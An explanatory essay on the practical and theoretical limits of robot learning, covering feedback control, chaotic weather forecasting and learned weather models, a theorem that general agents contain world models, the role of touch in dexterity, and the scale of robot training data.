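Since e is never larger than 0.001, x stays within 0.002 of zero, even after a million steps. The measurements are no better than before, and x would be just as unpredictable if the machine stopped correcting it. The machine succeeds because it only has to predict one step ahead.

It doesn't need an exact model for this either. If it assumes that deviations grow by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the next x is 2x − 1.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 1.5e, which keeps x within 0.003. Any assumed factor between 1 and 3 would keep x within some fixed limit.

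A robot can straighten a duvet without predicting every fold. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, keeps replacing its planned movements with ones based on newer images. A robot that can correct its mistakes several times a minute may not need to predict what will happen over the whole minute.

### When correction comes too late

Feedback works only if the measurements arrive quickly enough. If the machine in the example measures x only every five steps, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.032 before the next correction, and if it measures every ten steps, the deviation exceeds 1. More generally, control theorists have proved that a controller for a quantity whose deviations double at each step must receive, on average, at least one bit of information about that quantity per step, or it will eventually lose control. This limit holds in principle for a given rate of information, but engineers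 can often raise the rate with a faster sensor.

The corrections also have to be strong enough. Suppose the machine can push x by at most 0.5 per step. Once x exceeds 0.5, the doubling adds more than the machine can take away, so x keeps growing however accurately the machine measures it. A glass of water sliding across a bedside table similarly passes beyond correction when it goes over the edge. Some acts can't be corrected at all, such as giving a patient the wrong drug or pouring bleach on a coloured sheet. A robot has to foresee the consequences of such acts, because by the time it detects the mistake the damage has happened.

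Hidden states cause a different failure. If a second quantity also doubles at every step and no sensor detects it, controlling x won't stop it from growing. For example, a robot might smooth a duvet perfectly while a hot-water bottle leaks undetected into the mattress underneath.

Messiness alone is a poor guide to what a robot can do. Crumpled bedding is hard to predict, but it moves slowly, is mostly visible, and a bad pull usually doesn't damage it. A tidy kitchen with a pan of hot oil on the stove may be far more difficult, even though it contains fewer objects. A robot can sometimes make a task easier, for example by moving a nearby glass before pulling the duvet, but it first has to predict that the glass might fall.

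### Weather forecasts

Landgrebe and Smith use the weather as an example of a complex system. It is a good test of their claim about prediction because forecasters can't change a storm's path to match their forecast. They can only measure the atmosphere again and issue a new forecast.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the difficulty in 1961 when he restarted a computer simulation using the number 0.506 from a printout instead of the full 0.506127. The simulated weather soon looked completely different. If errors double every d days, a forecast lasts for

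T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

days, where e₀ is the error at the start and E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. With errors that double every two days and a starting error of 1/32 of E, the forecast lasts ten days. Halving the starting error adds only two more.

Under this formula, better measurements always allow predictions further ahead, with no final limit. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is different, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added two days, one day, half a day and so on, the total gain would never exceed four days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

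Traditional forecasting programs solve physics equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of reconstructed weather. It typically predicts the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures, according to its developers.

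Forecasting centres soon adopted the method. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. In July 2025 it added a learned system that produces many possible forecasts at once. The American weather agency NOAA introduced learned global models in December 2025. It said one needed only 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart but was worse at forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones.

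These results count against the claim that no sample from a complex system can be good enough to train on. The networks learned from a few decades of the Earth's weather and now often forecast better than programs built on the known physical equations. They still depend on such programs, which helped to reconstruct the past weather in their training data and usually supply the starting conditions for each forecast.

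Learned weather models have done less well on rare events. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of category 3 or above from a learned model's training data and tested it on category 5 storms. The model forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, which suggests that it had learned from storms elsewhere. In the same year, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that a physics-based model still beat leading learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

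So Landgrebe and Smith's worry about samples is justified for events unlike anything in the record. They could also say that the laws governing the atmosphere stay the same, whereas a society changes its own rules. That distinction is reasonable, but by drawing it they would give up the claim that the argument covers all complex systems.

Learned weather models have not removed the limit that chaos sets on forecasting. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that one such model could make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead if it started from the right conditions, but they found those conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. Tobias Selz and George Craig had earlier found that a learned model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such a model may make the atmosphere look more predictable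 than it is.

### What a capable agent must have learned

The machine in the feedback example had a single goal, while a household robot needs to pursue many, some of which take dozens of steps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that even this required no internal model, because a machine could keep observing the world directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves him wrong under certain conditions, showing that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its engineers gave it one.

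Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, where a given action in a given state leads to another state with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals with up to n stages, such as reaching one state and then another. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it may fall short. Then its choices alone are enough to calculate an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

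|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof treats the agent's choices rather like bets. Suppose a certain pull straightens a duvet corner 70% of the time. An experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals, either more than k successes in 100 attempts or at most k. A very competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 40 and "at most k" when k is 90. It will switch when k is near 70, which reveals the probability. An agent without this information couldn't choose well for every k.

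For an event with a probability of 50%, an agent with δ = 0.2 and goals of up to 101 stages must have learned the probability to within about 8 percentage points, or 4 points if its goals have up to 401 stages. This requirement does not apply to an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. They also tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

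Richens and colleagues see a limit on strong AI in this result. Training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and the world is open, complex and only partly recorded in data. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, they say, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn some things while doing them. It can then learn only as fast as it can act and observe the results.

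The theorem supports part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, because it connects general ability with prediction. But it applies equally to people, so it gives no reason to expect machines to be less capable than people. It also requires an agent to model probabilities, not to forecast each outcome. An agent that assigns a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has learned all there is to learn about the toss. Failing to predict how the coin will land doesn't count against it, because the theorem compares it with the best possible agent, which can't predict that either.

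The theorem requires little knowledge of rare events. An agent with δ = 0.2 and 101 stages could misjudge the probability of a one-in-a-thousand accident by half a percentage point, five times the true figure, so it could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the accident as impossible. The requirement becomes stricter as the agent improves or its goals get longer, but an agent that is competent at most things can still be ignorant of the most important accident.

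The proof also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment and that the probabilities never change. Landgrebe and Smith deny the second assumption for complex systems. Richens and colleagues expect even stronger constraints in more realistic settings, but they have not proved this, and they say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about things it cannot observe. For example, a robot's cameras show the same ridge in a duvet whether there is a folded blanket or a sleeping cat underneath, and the robot may have to press gently to find out which it is.

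## Touch, force and the robot's body

A robot that presses on a ridge in a duvet to check for a cat underneath has to sense how hard it is pressing, which most robots can barely do. Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this is why robots trained on video will not learn to use their hands as people do. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoid robots since 1992. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and some investors have asked him why anyone would want those when humanoids are coming.

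### Why video may not be enough

Brooks was responding to Figure and Tesla, which had both said in 2025 that they would train humanoids on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wore five cameras on helmets and backpacks while they did things like folding T-shirts. His argument has four steps:

- Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
- Networks learned to handle speech, images and text only after people had worked out how to capture and prepare those signals.
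- Nobody has done the same for touch.
- Training on video alone will therefore not produce human dexterity.

Speech recognition illustrates the second step. Software typically samples the sound 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. The network starts learning only after this preparation. Much of it came from telephone engineers, who had to find out how much of a voice they could discard before the listener stopped understanding it. For images, engineers copied part of the visual system of cats and monkeys, in which cells respond to the same small pattern wherever it appears. Text was already a recording of language. In all three cases, people had long been storing the signal so that others could hear, see or read it elsewhere,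 whereas nobody can record the feel of a duvet and play it back.

Preparing the data may matter less than Brooks thinks. Since about 2020, researchers have used more data to train networks to recognise speech from the raw sound wave, and to train networks with much less built-in structure to recognise images. But the training still required recordings, which microphones and cameras had produced in enormous numbers. The shortage of touch recordings is therefore a more serious obstacle than the lack of a good way to process them.

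One reader of the essay pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about language models, claiming that they would need experience of the things words refer to. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a language model learns from text and has to produce text, whereas a robot has to produce forces, and a video shows only their visible effects, such as a sponge flattening under a hand. The robot must either infer the forces from these effects or discover them by trying.

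### What people lose when their fingers go numb

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands* divides them into four types, two that adapt quickly and two that adapt slowly. Some of the fast-adapting ones detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. *Selectivity and Longevity of Peripheral-Nerve and Machine Interfaces* gives a density of about 241 receptors per square centimetre in the fingertip and 58 in the palm. *Skin and Mechanoreceptor Contribution to Tactile Input for Perception* reports that neighbouring nerve fibres in the finger pad respond to areas of skin about a millimetre apart. People also sense force through their muscles and tendons.

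Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

She does light the match, however. In a comment on the essay, a robotics researcher signing as "Oliver" said he was struck by how quickly she adapted. After relying on touch all her life, she found another method in about 20 seconds. The video is therefore better evidence about speed than about ability. Brooks is inconsistent about which he means. He told one reader that humanoid companies are betting on matching people's speed, but told another that he was not arguing about speed at all, only that current methods won't learn the tasks.

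*Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (Ung, Magnotti and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that supports Oliver's reading. The researchers used injections to numb the thumb, index finger and middle finger of 11 people, who then moved metal pegs 6 mm thick into holes 6.5 mm wide and back again. Before the injections, participants could distinguish two points 3 or 4 mm apart on their fingertips, but afterwards they could not do so even at 15 mm. Everyone still completed the task, but they took much longer and pressed with different forces. They also watched the numb hand more closely, even when it was empty. Injections of salt water, which six of them received for comparison, had little effect.

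People with numb fingers don't necessarily drop things. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it and gripped it about as hard as before the anaesthetic. In earlier experiments, people who pinched lighter objects between two numb digits squeezed far too hard.

These people could still feel the rest of the hand and the effort in their muscles, and they had decades of practice, so the experiments may underestimate how much a robot without touch would lose. But they show that eyesight can replace much of the sensation in the fingertips when the hand is in view. Touch matters most where vision fails, as in Brooks's example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising the objects there and pulling out the right one. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*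 gives the similar example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag.

### Why contact is difficult to control

A small error in the position of a robot's hand can be harmless or destructive, depending on the material it touches. The hand meets almost no resistance in the air, but the force can rise suddenly on contact. Suppose a hard metal fingertip and a table together have a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre. If the robot aims 1 mm too low, it presses with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If it aims 1 cm too low, it presses with 100 newtons, unless its motors give way or something breaks. On a foam cushion with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per millimetre, a 1 mm error produces only 0.1 newtons.

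Slipping is another sudden change. Imagine a robot lifting a glass of water with a total mass m of 0.3 kg by pressing a finger against each side with force N. Friction at each finger can support at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on both surfaces. The two fingers can hold the glass only if

2μN ≥ mg, so N ≥ mg / 2μ

With g = 9.8 m/s², the glass weighs 2.94 newtons. If μ is 0.6, each finger has to press with at least 2.45 newtons. A robot might add a 20% safety margin and press with 2.94 newtons, which is enough for any μ down to 0.5 if it lifts slowly. Even if μ is 0.6, accelerating the glass upwards at 2 m/s² raises the minimum to 2.95 newtons, which uses up the whole margin.

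Now suppose the glass is wet and μ is really 0.3. The fingers would need to press with 4.9 newtons, but at 2.94 they can support only 2 × 0.3 × 2.94 = 1.76 newtons. The remaining 1.18 newtons accelerate the glass downwards at about 3.9 m/s². It slips the first millimetre in 23 milliseconds, less than the time between two frames of an ordinary 30-frames-a-second camera. After a fifth of a second, it has slipped nearly 8 cm. In practice it would probably fall faster, since friction usually decreases once surfaces start to slide.

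People need roughly 70 milliseconds to tighten their grip after a slip, and in that time this glass would drop about a centimetre, so they can't rely on reflexes alone. Johansson found that they use an object's appearance to judge what it is made of and how much force it will need, and quickly correct themselves if they are wrong.

A robot could squeeze harder, as people with numb fingers often do. With 6 newtons per finger, it could hold the glass even if μ were as low as 0.25. But a full paper cup of the same weight might buckle at 4 newtons. The robot can safely hold a dry cup with between 2.45 and 4 newtons per finger. If the cup is wet, no squeezing force is safe, and the robot has to support it from underneath, as a person would.

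Food and cloth complicate this further because they change shape under the fingers. A ripe tomato flattens where the robot grips it, and its skin may split before the robot detects any change in force. The layers of a folded sheet may slide against each other even when the fingers hold the outer one firmly.

Soft fingers avoid some of these problems without any sensing. If engineers cover the hard fingertip with a pad with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, aiming 1 mm too low produces about 0.9 newtons of force instead of 10. The pad also moulds to the object. Oliver reports that his group's soft robot hands can manipulate objects for long periods with no sensors, even when the researchers change the direction of gravity.

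### Sensors and hands in 2025 and 2026

Individual artificial fingertips have become very sensitive. Meta announced one in 2024, called Digit 360, that it says can resolve details of 7 thousandths of a millimetre, far finer than the spacing of touch receptors in human skin. In October 2025 Figure said that the fingertips of its third humanoid could detect a force equal to the weight of 3 grams, about 1% of the force with which each finger presses on the glass. But sensitivity to pressure doesn't solve the problem of the wet glass, because a finger pressing equally hard on a wet glass and a dry one measures the same pressure. The robot also has to detect sideways force or the first signs of slipping.

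Force sensing has reached warehouses in a simpler form. In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric compartments with a tool that looks nothing like a hand. Its force sensors detect contact and measure how hard it is pushing. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses.

Researchers are also trying to record touch from people. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to their own, about 10 cm away. The person's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose touch sensors record each contact, and the person feels some resistance at the joints. The recordings pair human decisions with touch data, which video lacks. Genesis AI, a robotics start-up, unveiled a commercial version in May 2026. IBM reports that workers wear gloves with sensors,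 and that the company's robot hand closely copies human anatomy so that it can reproduce their movements. Genesis AI's videos show the hand cracking an egg and solving a Rubik's Cube in mid-air, but IBM's report includes no success rates.

### What simple grippers and cameras can do

Most robots that fold laundry have neither a human-like hand nor a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, relied on camera images and joint positions. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, explains that robots can fold a towel this way because the task requires little force at the wrist, the fingers only have to open and close, the robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and an error of 1 to 3 cm does no harm.

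Success with laundry therefore doesn't refute Brooks, who was writing about everything human hands can do. Holson proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which have simple two-fingered grippers, had managed several tasks from Holson's list, including opening a lock with a key and washing a greasy pan, though the gripper was too wide to go into a shirt sleeve. These results, like the jar lids and zips that Generalist AI's robots opened, suggest that robots using cameras can do more fiddly work than Holson's explanation implies. But the companies reported these results themselves, and in every case the robot could see what it was doing, so none of the tasks involved finding something by feel, such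 as a shirt in a gym bag.

Figure has moved towards Brooks's position, with a January 2026 system that uses fingertip pressure and palm cameras. But the large gain from pretraining in its September tests shows that recordings of human behaviour contain information a robot can use. Figure combined the recordings with training on each chore, so the result doesn't show what video could do alone. Brooks told a reader that he doesn't object to adding other sensors. He claims only that conventional cameras will not be enough by themselves, and few companies now seem to rely solely on them.

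### What is missing

The main challenge in touch sensing is extending what works on one fingertip to a whole hand. Engineers would have to cover the fingers and palm with sensors that bend, survive knocks and water, and are cheap to replace. Brooks insists that measuring the motors' effort can't replace these sensors, because some of the information is available only where the skin meets the object. Recordings of touch are also scarce compared with video.

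The hands are a separate problem. Two parallel fingers that open and close have been the standard robot hand since the 1960s, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. A hand that closes once every five seconds for 16 hours a day will close about 3.5 million times in 300 days. A human-like hand has many small joints and cables that could fail, and better training data would not make them last longer.

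Brooks also thinks companies are teaching their robots the wrong thing. He says a policy maps current sensor readings to immediate actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Someone looking for a match expects to feel its edge, then its weight, and responds differently if either is missing. This criticism is partly out of date, because π0.7 can work through a job in steps. But π0.7 has no touch readings to help it adjust those steps, so it doesn't test Brooks's proposal.

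Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, complains that current training reduces robots to "just apps with legs and arms". He distinguishes being situated, which means responding to what is happening nearby, from being embodied, which means physically exchanging forces. A talking robot face can be situated without being embodied. He accepts suction grippers as an exception. Once a robot has chosen where to place a suction cup, the soft cup and the suction complete the grasp, so a robot might learn to use one from images alone.

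### Bennett's argument about software and bodies

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues formally that intelligence depends on a body. He objects to treating software as a mind whose intelligence is the same whatever it runs on. He calls this "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance from the body.

His starting point is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Researchers once thought it was the most intelligent agent possible. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For an agent that only predicts, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015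 that the choice of language can permanently affect an agent that acts. In one language, the shortest program might imply that leaving a room is fatal, and an agent that believes this may never leave and discover that it is false.

Bennett writes the software as f₁, the machine that interprets it as f₂ and the surrounding world, including the body, as f₃. We can observe only the performance of the whole, f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about f₁ alone is incomplete. In the fingertip example, a gripper that the software closes 1 mm too far presses with 10 newtons if its fingertips are hard and 0.9 newtons if they are soft. The same program might therefore crush an egg with hard fingertips but pick it up with soft ones.

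To make claims that don't depend on an arbitrary interpreter, Bennett describes a system by its vocabulary, the finite set of facts that can be true or false within it. A policy can use only combinations of these facts. Suppose a robot's vocabulary includes what its camera registers but nothing about slipping. If a glass held firmly and one that has just started to slip look the same to the camera, they produce the same description, and no policy can respond to them differently, however long the robot trains, unless a slip sensor adds the missing fact.

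Bennett equates intelligence with learning a task from as few examples as possible. He argues that the best policy is the "weakest" correct one, the one that rules out as little as possible beyond what the task requires. A richer vocabulary of distinctions can allow weaker correct policies. Intelligence reaches its upper bound with a vocabulary that includes every possible distinction, which no finite machine can have. Even 20 yes-or-no facts can form over a million combinations, and Bennett notes that too large a vocabulary could make tasks unmanageable. He concludes that AI will be safer but more limited than theorists have assumed.

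The bound also applies to people, since they have a finite number of nerves, and it doesn't show how close a robot could get to it. The proof also assumes that every possible task is equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that the environment doesn't favour any goal over another, but people do, and a robot that is good at the small fraction of tasks they care about could be very useful. He is right on the more basic point that a success rate depends on the combination of software, body and setting. Even so, not every body needs its own software, since π0.7 could control two very different pairs of arms.

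### A practical limit

Brooks leaves open the possibility that machines will become dexterous. He is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing "at least for the next ten years", but admits that he may be wrong to doubt that learning is the right approach at all. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040, adding "I hope!" to the later date.

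Nothing in the physics of contact contradicts him. A robot cannot respond to a slip that its sensors don't detect, however much it is trained, but engineers can add a sensor. They can also use softer fingers, faster motors or a different grip. Human hands show that a physical device can do all of this, although they don't show how to build one at a reasonable price.

Brooks suspects that robots will often use specialised tools, such as different grippers for fruit, clothing and small mechanical parts, instead of copies of the human hand. He most wants robots to help frail people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet. He thinks no current robot can sense and control force nearly well enough for this, and that more data will not solve the design and materials problems. Handling a person leaves less room for error than handling a duvet. Someone leaning on the robot may shift their weight without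 warning, and the robot has to yield a little without letting them fall.

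## Getting enough physical experience: recorded data and simulation

Engineers can give a robot better hands and sensors, but it still has to learn how to use them. Language models learned from books, websites and code that people had already written for their own purposes, but no comparable record of physical action exists. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that evidence about contact, failure and recovery has to come from running a robot or a simulator. According to the argument from data, robots therefore cannot improve the way language models did, or at least not nearly as fast.

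This claim is about a practical limit, since more recording could in principle fill the gap. Its importance depends on how much experience a robot needs and how quickly people can supply it.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, a 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of amounted to about one year.

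He explains the calculation in Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview. Someone at Physical Intelligence had suggested measuring both kinds of data in hours. If a book takes two hours to read, the training data of a large vision-language model would take about 1.2 billion hours. Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of robot data, which Goldberg counts as one year's work, so the wait is

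1,200,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 hours per year = 120,000 years

Data collection is already faster than the constant rate the calculation assumes. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reported that the company was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the wait falls to about 2,300 years. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours at the time and more than half a million five months later. If half a million hours doubled every year, the total would pass 1.2 billion in a little over eleven years. At a wage of $10 an hour, the recording alone would cost $12 billion.

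It also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of action. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post by a robotics researcher, instead assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second and needs 2 trillion, as many as the language model Llama 2 was trained on. One robot working without a break would take about 6,300 years to collect that many. After a generous allowance for idle time and useless recordings, the post arrives at 70,000 years, which a fleet of 1,000 robots would cut to 70. It then assumes that every year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of human video, and divides by ten twice to reach 0.7 years. But that adds up to 21 years of data for each year of robot data, not 100, so the answer should be about 3.3 years. Even that holds only if simulation and video can replace robot data, which the post admits may be wrong.

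The size of the gap depends heavily on what people count. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled robot dataset, has 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used to train a large language model. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an investor's analysis, quotes him estimating that gap at one to two orders of magnitude, and calculates that closing it would take about 1 million hours.

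Robots also do not have to learn everything from robot data. π0.7 was built on a model already trained on images and text, so it did not need robot recordings to learn what a sweet potato looks like. Goldberg calls his own comparison "somewhat naive" and does not expect the gap to last 100,000 years. He is certain that general-purpose robots will come, but doubts they will arrive within five years.

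Counting hours of recorded data can also make the problem look easier than it is. *Teach and Grow* notes that near collisions, unstable grasps and the situations that follow an earlier mistake are the least likely to appear in successful demonstrations. Another 10,000 hours of people folding towels correctly would therefore teach a robot little about how to recover from an unstable grasp.

### Where the recordings come from

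In teleoperation, a person controls the robot while a computer records its camera images and the position of every motor. The recordings contain only movements that the robot can make. But they are slow and expensive to produce, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) observes that operators often hesitate, move inefficiently or fail. Operators usually feel no resistance from the objects and see the effect of their movements after a delay. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports about 10,000 hours of robot data for Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, and 20,000 for the newer LingBot-VLA. *Being-H0.5* (2026) pooled 14,000 hours from 30 types of robot.

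Handheld grippers allow engineers to record data without a robot. A worker does an ordinary job with a pair of grippers that carry cameras and track their own position. *WALL-SS* (2026) describes how engineers can convert the movements into the same form as a robot's if they have calibrated the equipment. Because the worker feels the objects directly, the movements are faster and smoother than in teleoperation. However, the recordings do not show whether a robot's arm could follow the same path, and a worker with two-fingered grippers can't demonstrate tasks that need five fingers.

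Generalist AI collected its half a million hours with low-cost devices that people wear. The company says that the pretraining data for GEN-1, the model it released in April 2026, contained no robot data. It added robot data only after pretraining, with roughly one hour of robot recordings for each new task. The company's total isn't directly comparable with Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours, because Goldberg was counting recordings that include a robot's motor commands.

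First-person video is cheaper still, since a worker needs only a head-mounted camera and can use bare hands. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but says it is extremely difficult to recover precise finger movements from flat images. Purpose-made recordings make this easier because engineers know the camera's position and can add a second camera to measure depth. They still don't record forces or touch.

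Video doesn't record forces, but how much that matters depends on the task. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's humanoid learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes to a place someone named, such as the fridge. The network only had to output a direction and a speed, so it didn't need data on forces.

Robots already at work can record their own experience, including their mistakes. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Goldberg says that a model trained on just 1% of this data picks up packages more accurately than its predecessor, which had learned in simulation. But robots record only the jobs they can already do, so Ambi's data has no examples of other tasks, such as handling a duvet. Ambi's business plan, which Goldberg wants other companies to follow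 too, is to expand step by step from warehouses to factories and then to homes, using conventional engineering wherever learning is not yet reliable.

Most of these sizes come from the companies and research groups that own the recordings:

| Recordings | Source of the data | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, a public dataset | Teleoperated single arms | 365 |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | Teleoperated robots | 10,000 |
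| LingBot-VLA | Robots | 20,000 |
| NVIDIA's open human dataset | First-person video | 100,000 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting packages | 190,000 |
| Generalist AI, for GEN-1 | Wearable devices | More than 500,000 |

The DROID figure is the amount that *UniWAM* (2026) used, and the Ambi figure is 22 years converted into hours. The NVIDIA figure comes from *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post for NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for training AI. University researchers mostly depend on the public datasets, which are much smaller than the largest private ones.

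### How performance changes with more data

Researchers use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of training data, to estimate what more recordings would achieve. Generalist AI pretrained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data, up to 270,000 hours, and then trained them all on the same 16 sets of tasks. It measured how far each version's predicted next movements were from those in recordings that it had held back. The error L fell with the number of recorded movement sequences D according to a power law:

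L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

The constants D꜀ and α depend on the task. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The improvement is predictable, but each further reduction of the same proportion requires another tenfold increase in data. It also depends on the size of the network, since models with about 1 billion parameters stopped improving early while those with 6 or 7 billion continued.

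Generalist AI also tested real robots, with evaluators who did not know which version they were scoring. More pretraining raised the success rate even when the robots had only 5.6 hours of task-specific training. The highest rates, up to 99%, required more than 550 hours of task-specific training in addition to pretraining.

With far less task data, GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99% on three jobs (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% without pretraining. But GEN-1 had more computing power, better training methods and practice by trial and error as well as more data, so the company's comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement over GEN-0 came from data.

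*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) isolates the effect of data better. It reports success rates after pretraining on four amounts of data, measured on skills for which the robots had no specific training. On one type of robot, success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. Each doubling of the data added about 2.5 percentage points up to 5,000 hours and about 6.5 points after that. If success kept rising by 6.5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours, but four measurements are too few to justify much confidence in that figure.

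Nearly all of the 20 groups of skills improved. The exception was working a zip, which the robots never managed in 240 attempts across two types of robot and all four amounts of data. More data of the same sort may not help with a skill like this. Generalist AI's robots did open zips, so the failure doesn't show a general limit on learned policies.

Human video seems to follow similar patterns. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person recordings. Each doubling of the data reduced the prediction error by almost exactly the same amount, and the robots' performance improved as the error fell. In *Motus2* (2026), robots with the same final training on five delicate tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb, succeeded in 51% of attempts after pretraining on human recordings and in none without it. Adding an intermediate stage of training on robot data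 raised the rate to 84%. These results agree with Figure's finding that pretraining on human behaviour greatly improved Helix 2.5, and they suggest that human and robot recordings contribute different things.

All these groups tested their own models. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, summarises the broadest outside evidence, Sartor and Thompson's (2025) meta-analysis of 327 papers. They found that robot performance generally improves as a power law with more data, larger models and more computing power, and faster than performance on language tasks. Researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments, which may exaggerate the trend. *Physical AI* also warns that most success rates come from tens or hundreds of attempts, too few to determine the power law's exponent precisely.

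The amount of data a robot needs also rises with the accuracy of the job. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including putting a peg into a hole, and found that the number of demonstrations N required for a given success rate fits

log N = a + b / (P − c)

where P is the permitted error and the other letters are constants. For example, suppose that c is 0 and that a robot needs 100 demonstrations for a tolerance of 2 mm and 1,000 for 1 mm. By the same formula, it would need 100,000 for half a millimetre. Laundry, which allows errors of a centimetre or more, is therefore a poor guide to how much data assembling a watch would take. As P approaches c, the required number grows without bound, so a robot that needs more accuracy than that would need a different method or better equipment.

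### Why a lower prediction error can leave success unchanged

A scaling law for prediction error is useful only if robots with lower errors succeed more often. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested this on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. It compared four kinds of policy, trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, by their errors on 25 further demonstrations and their success in 930 runs on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

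The average can hide errors in the few movements that determine the outcome. In a task of 1,000 motor commands, for example, ten might close the gripper while the rest move the arm through empty air. A policy that gets only the 990 easy commands right has an excellent average but never picks anything up.

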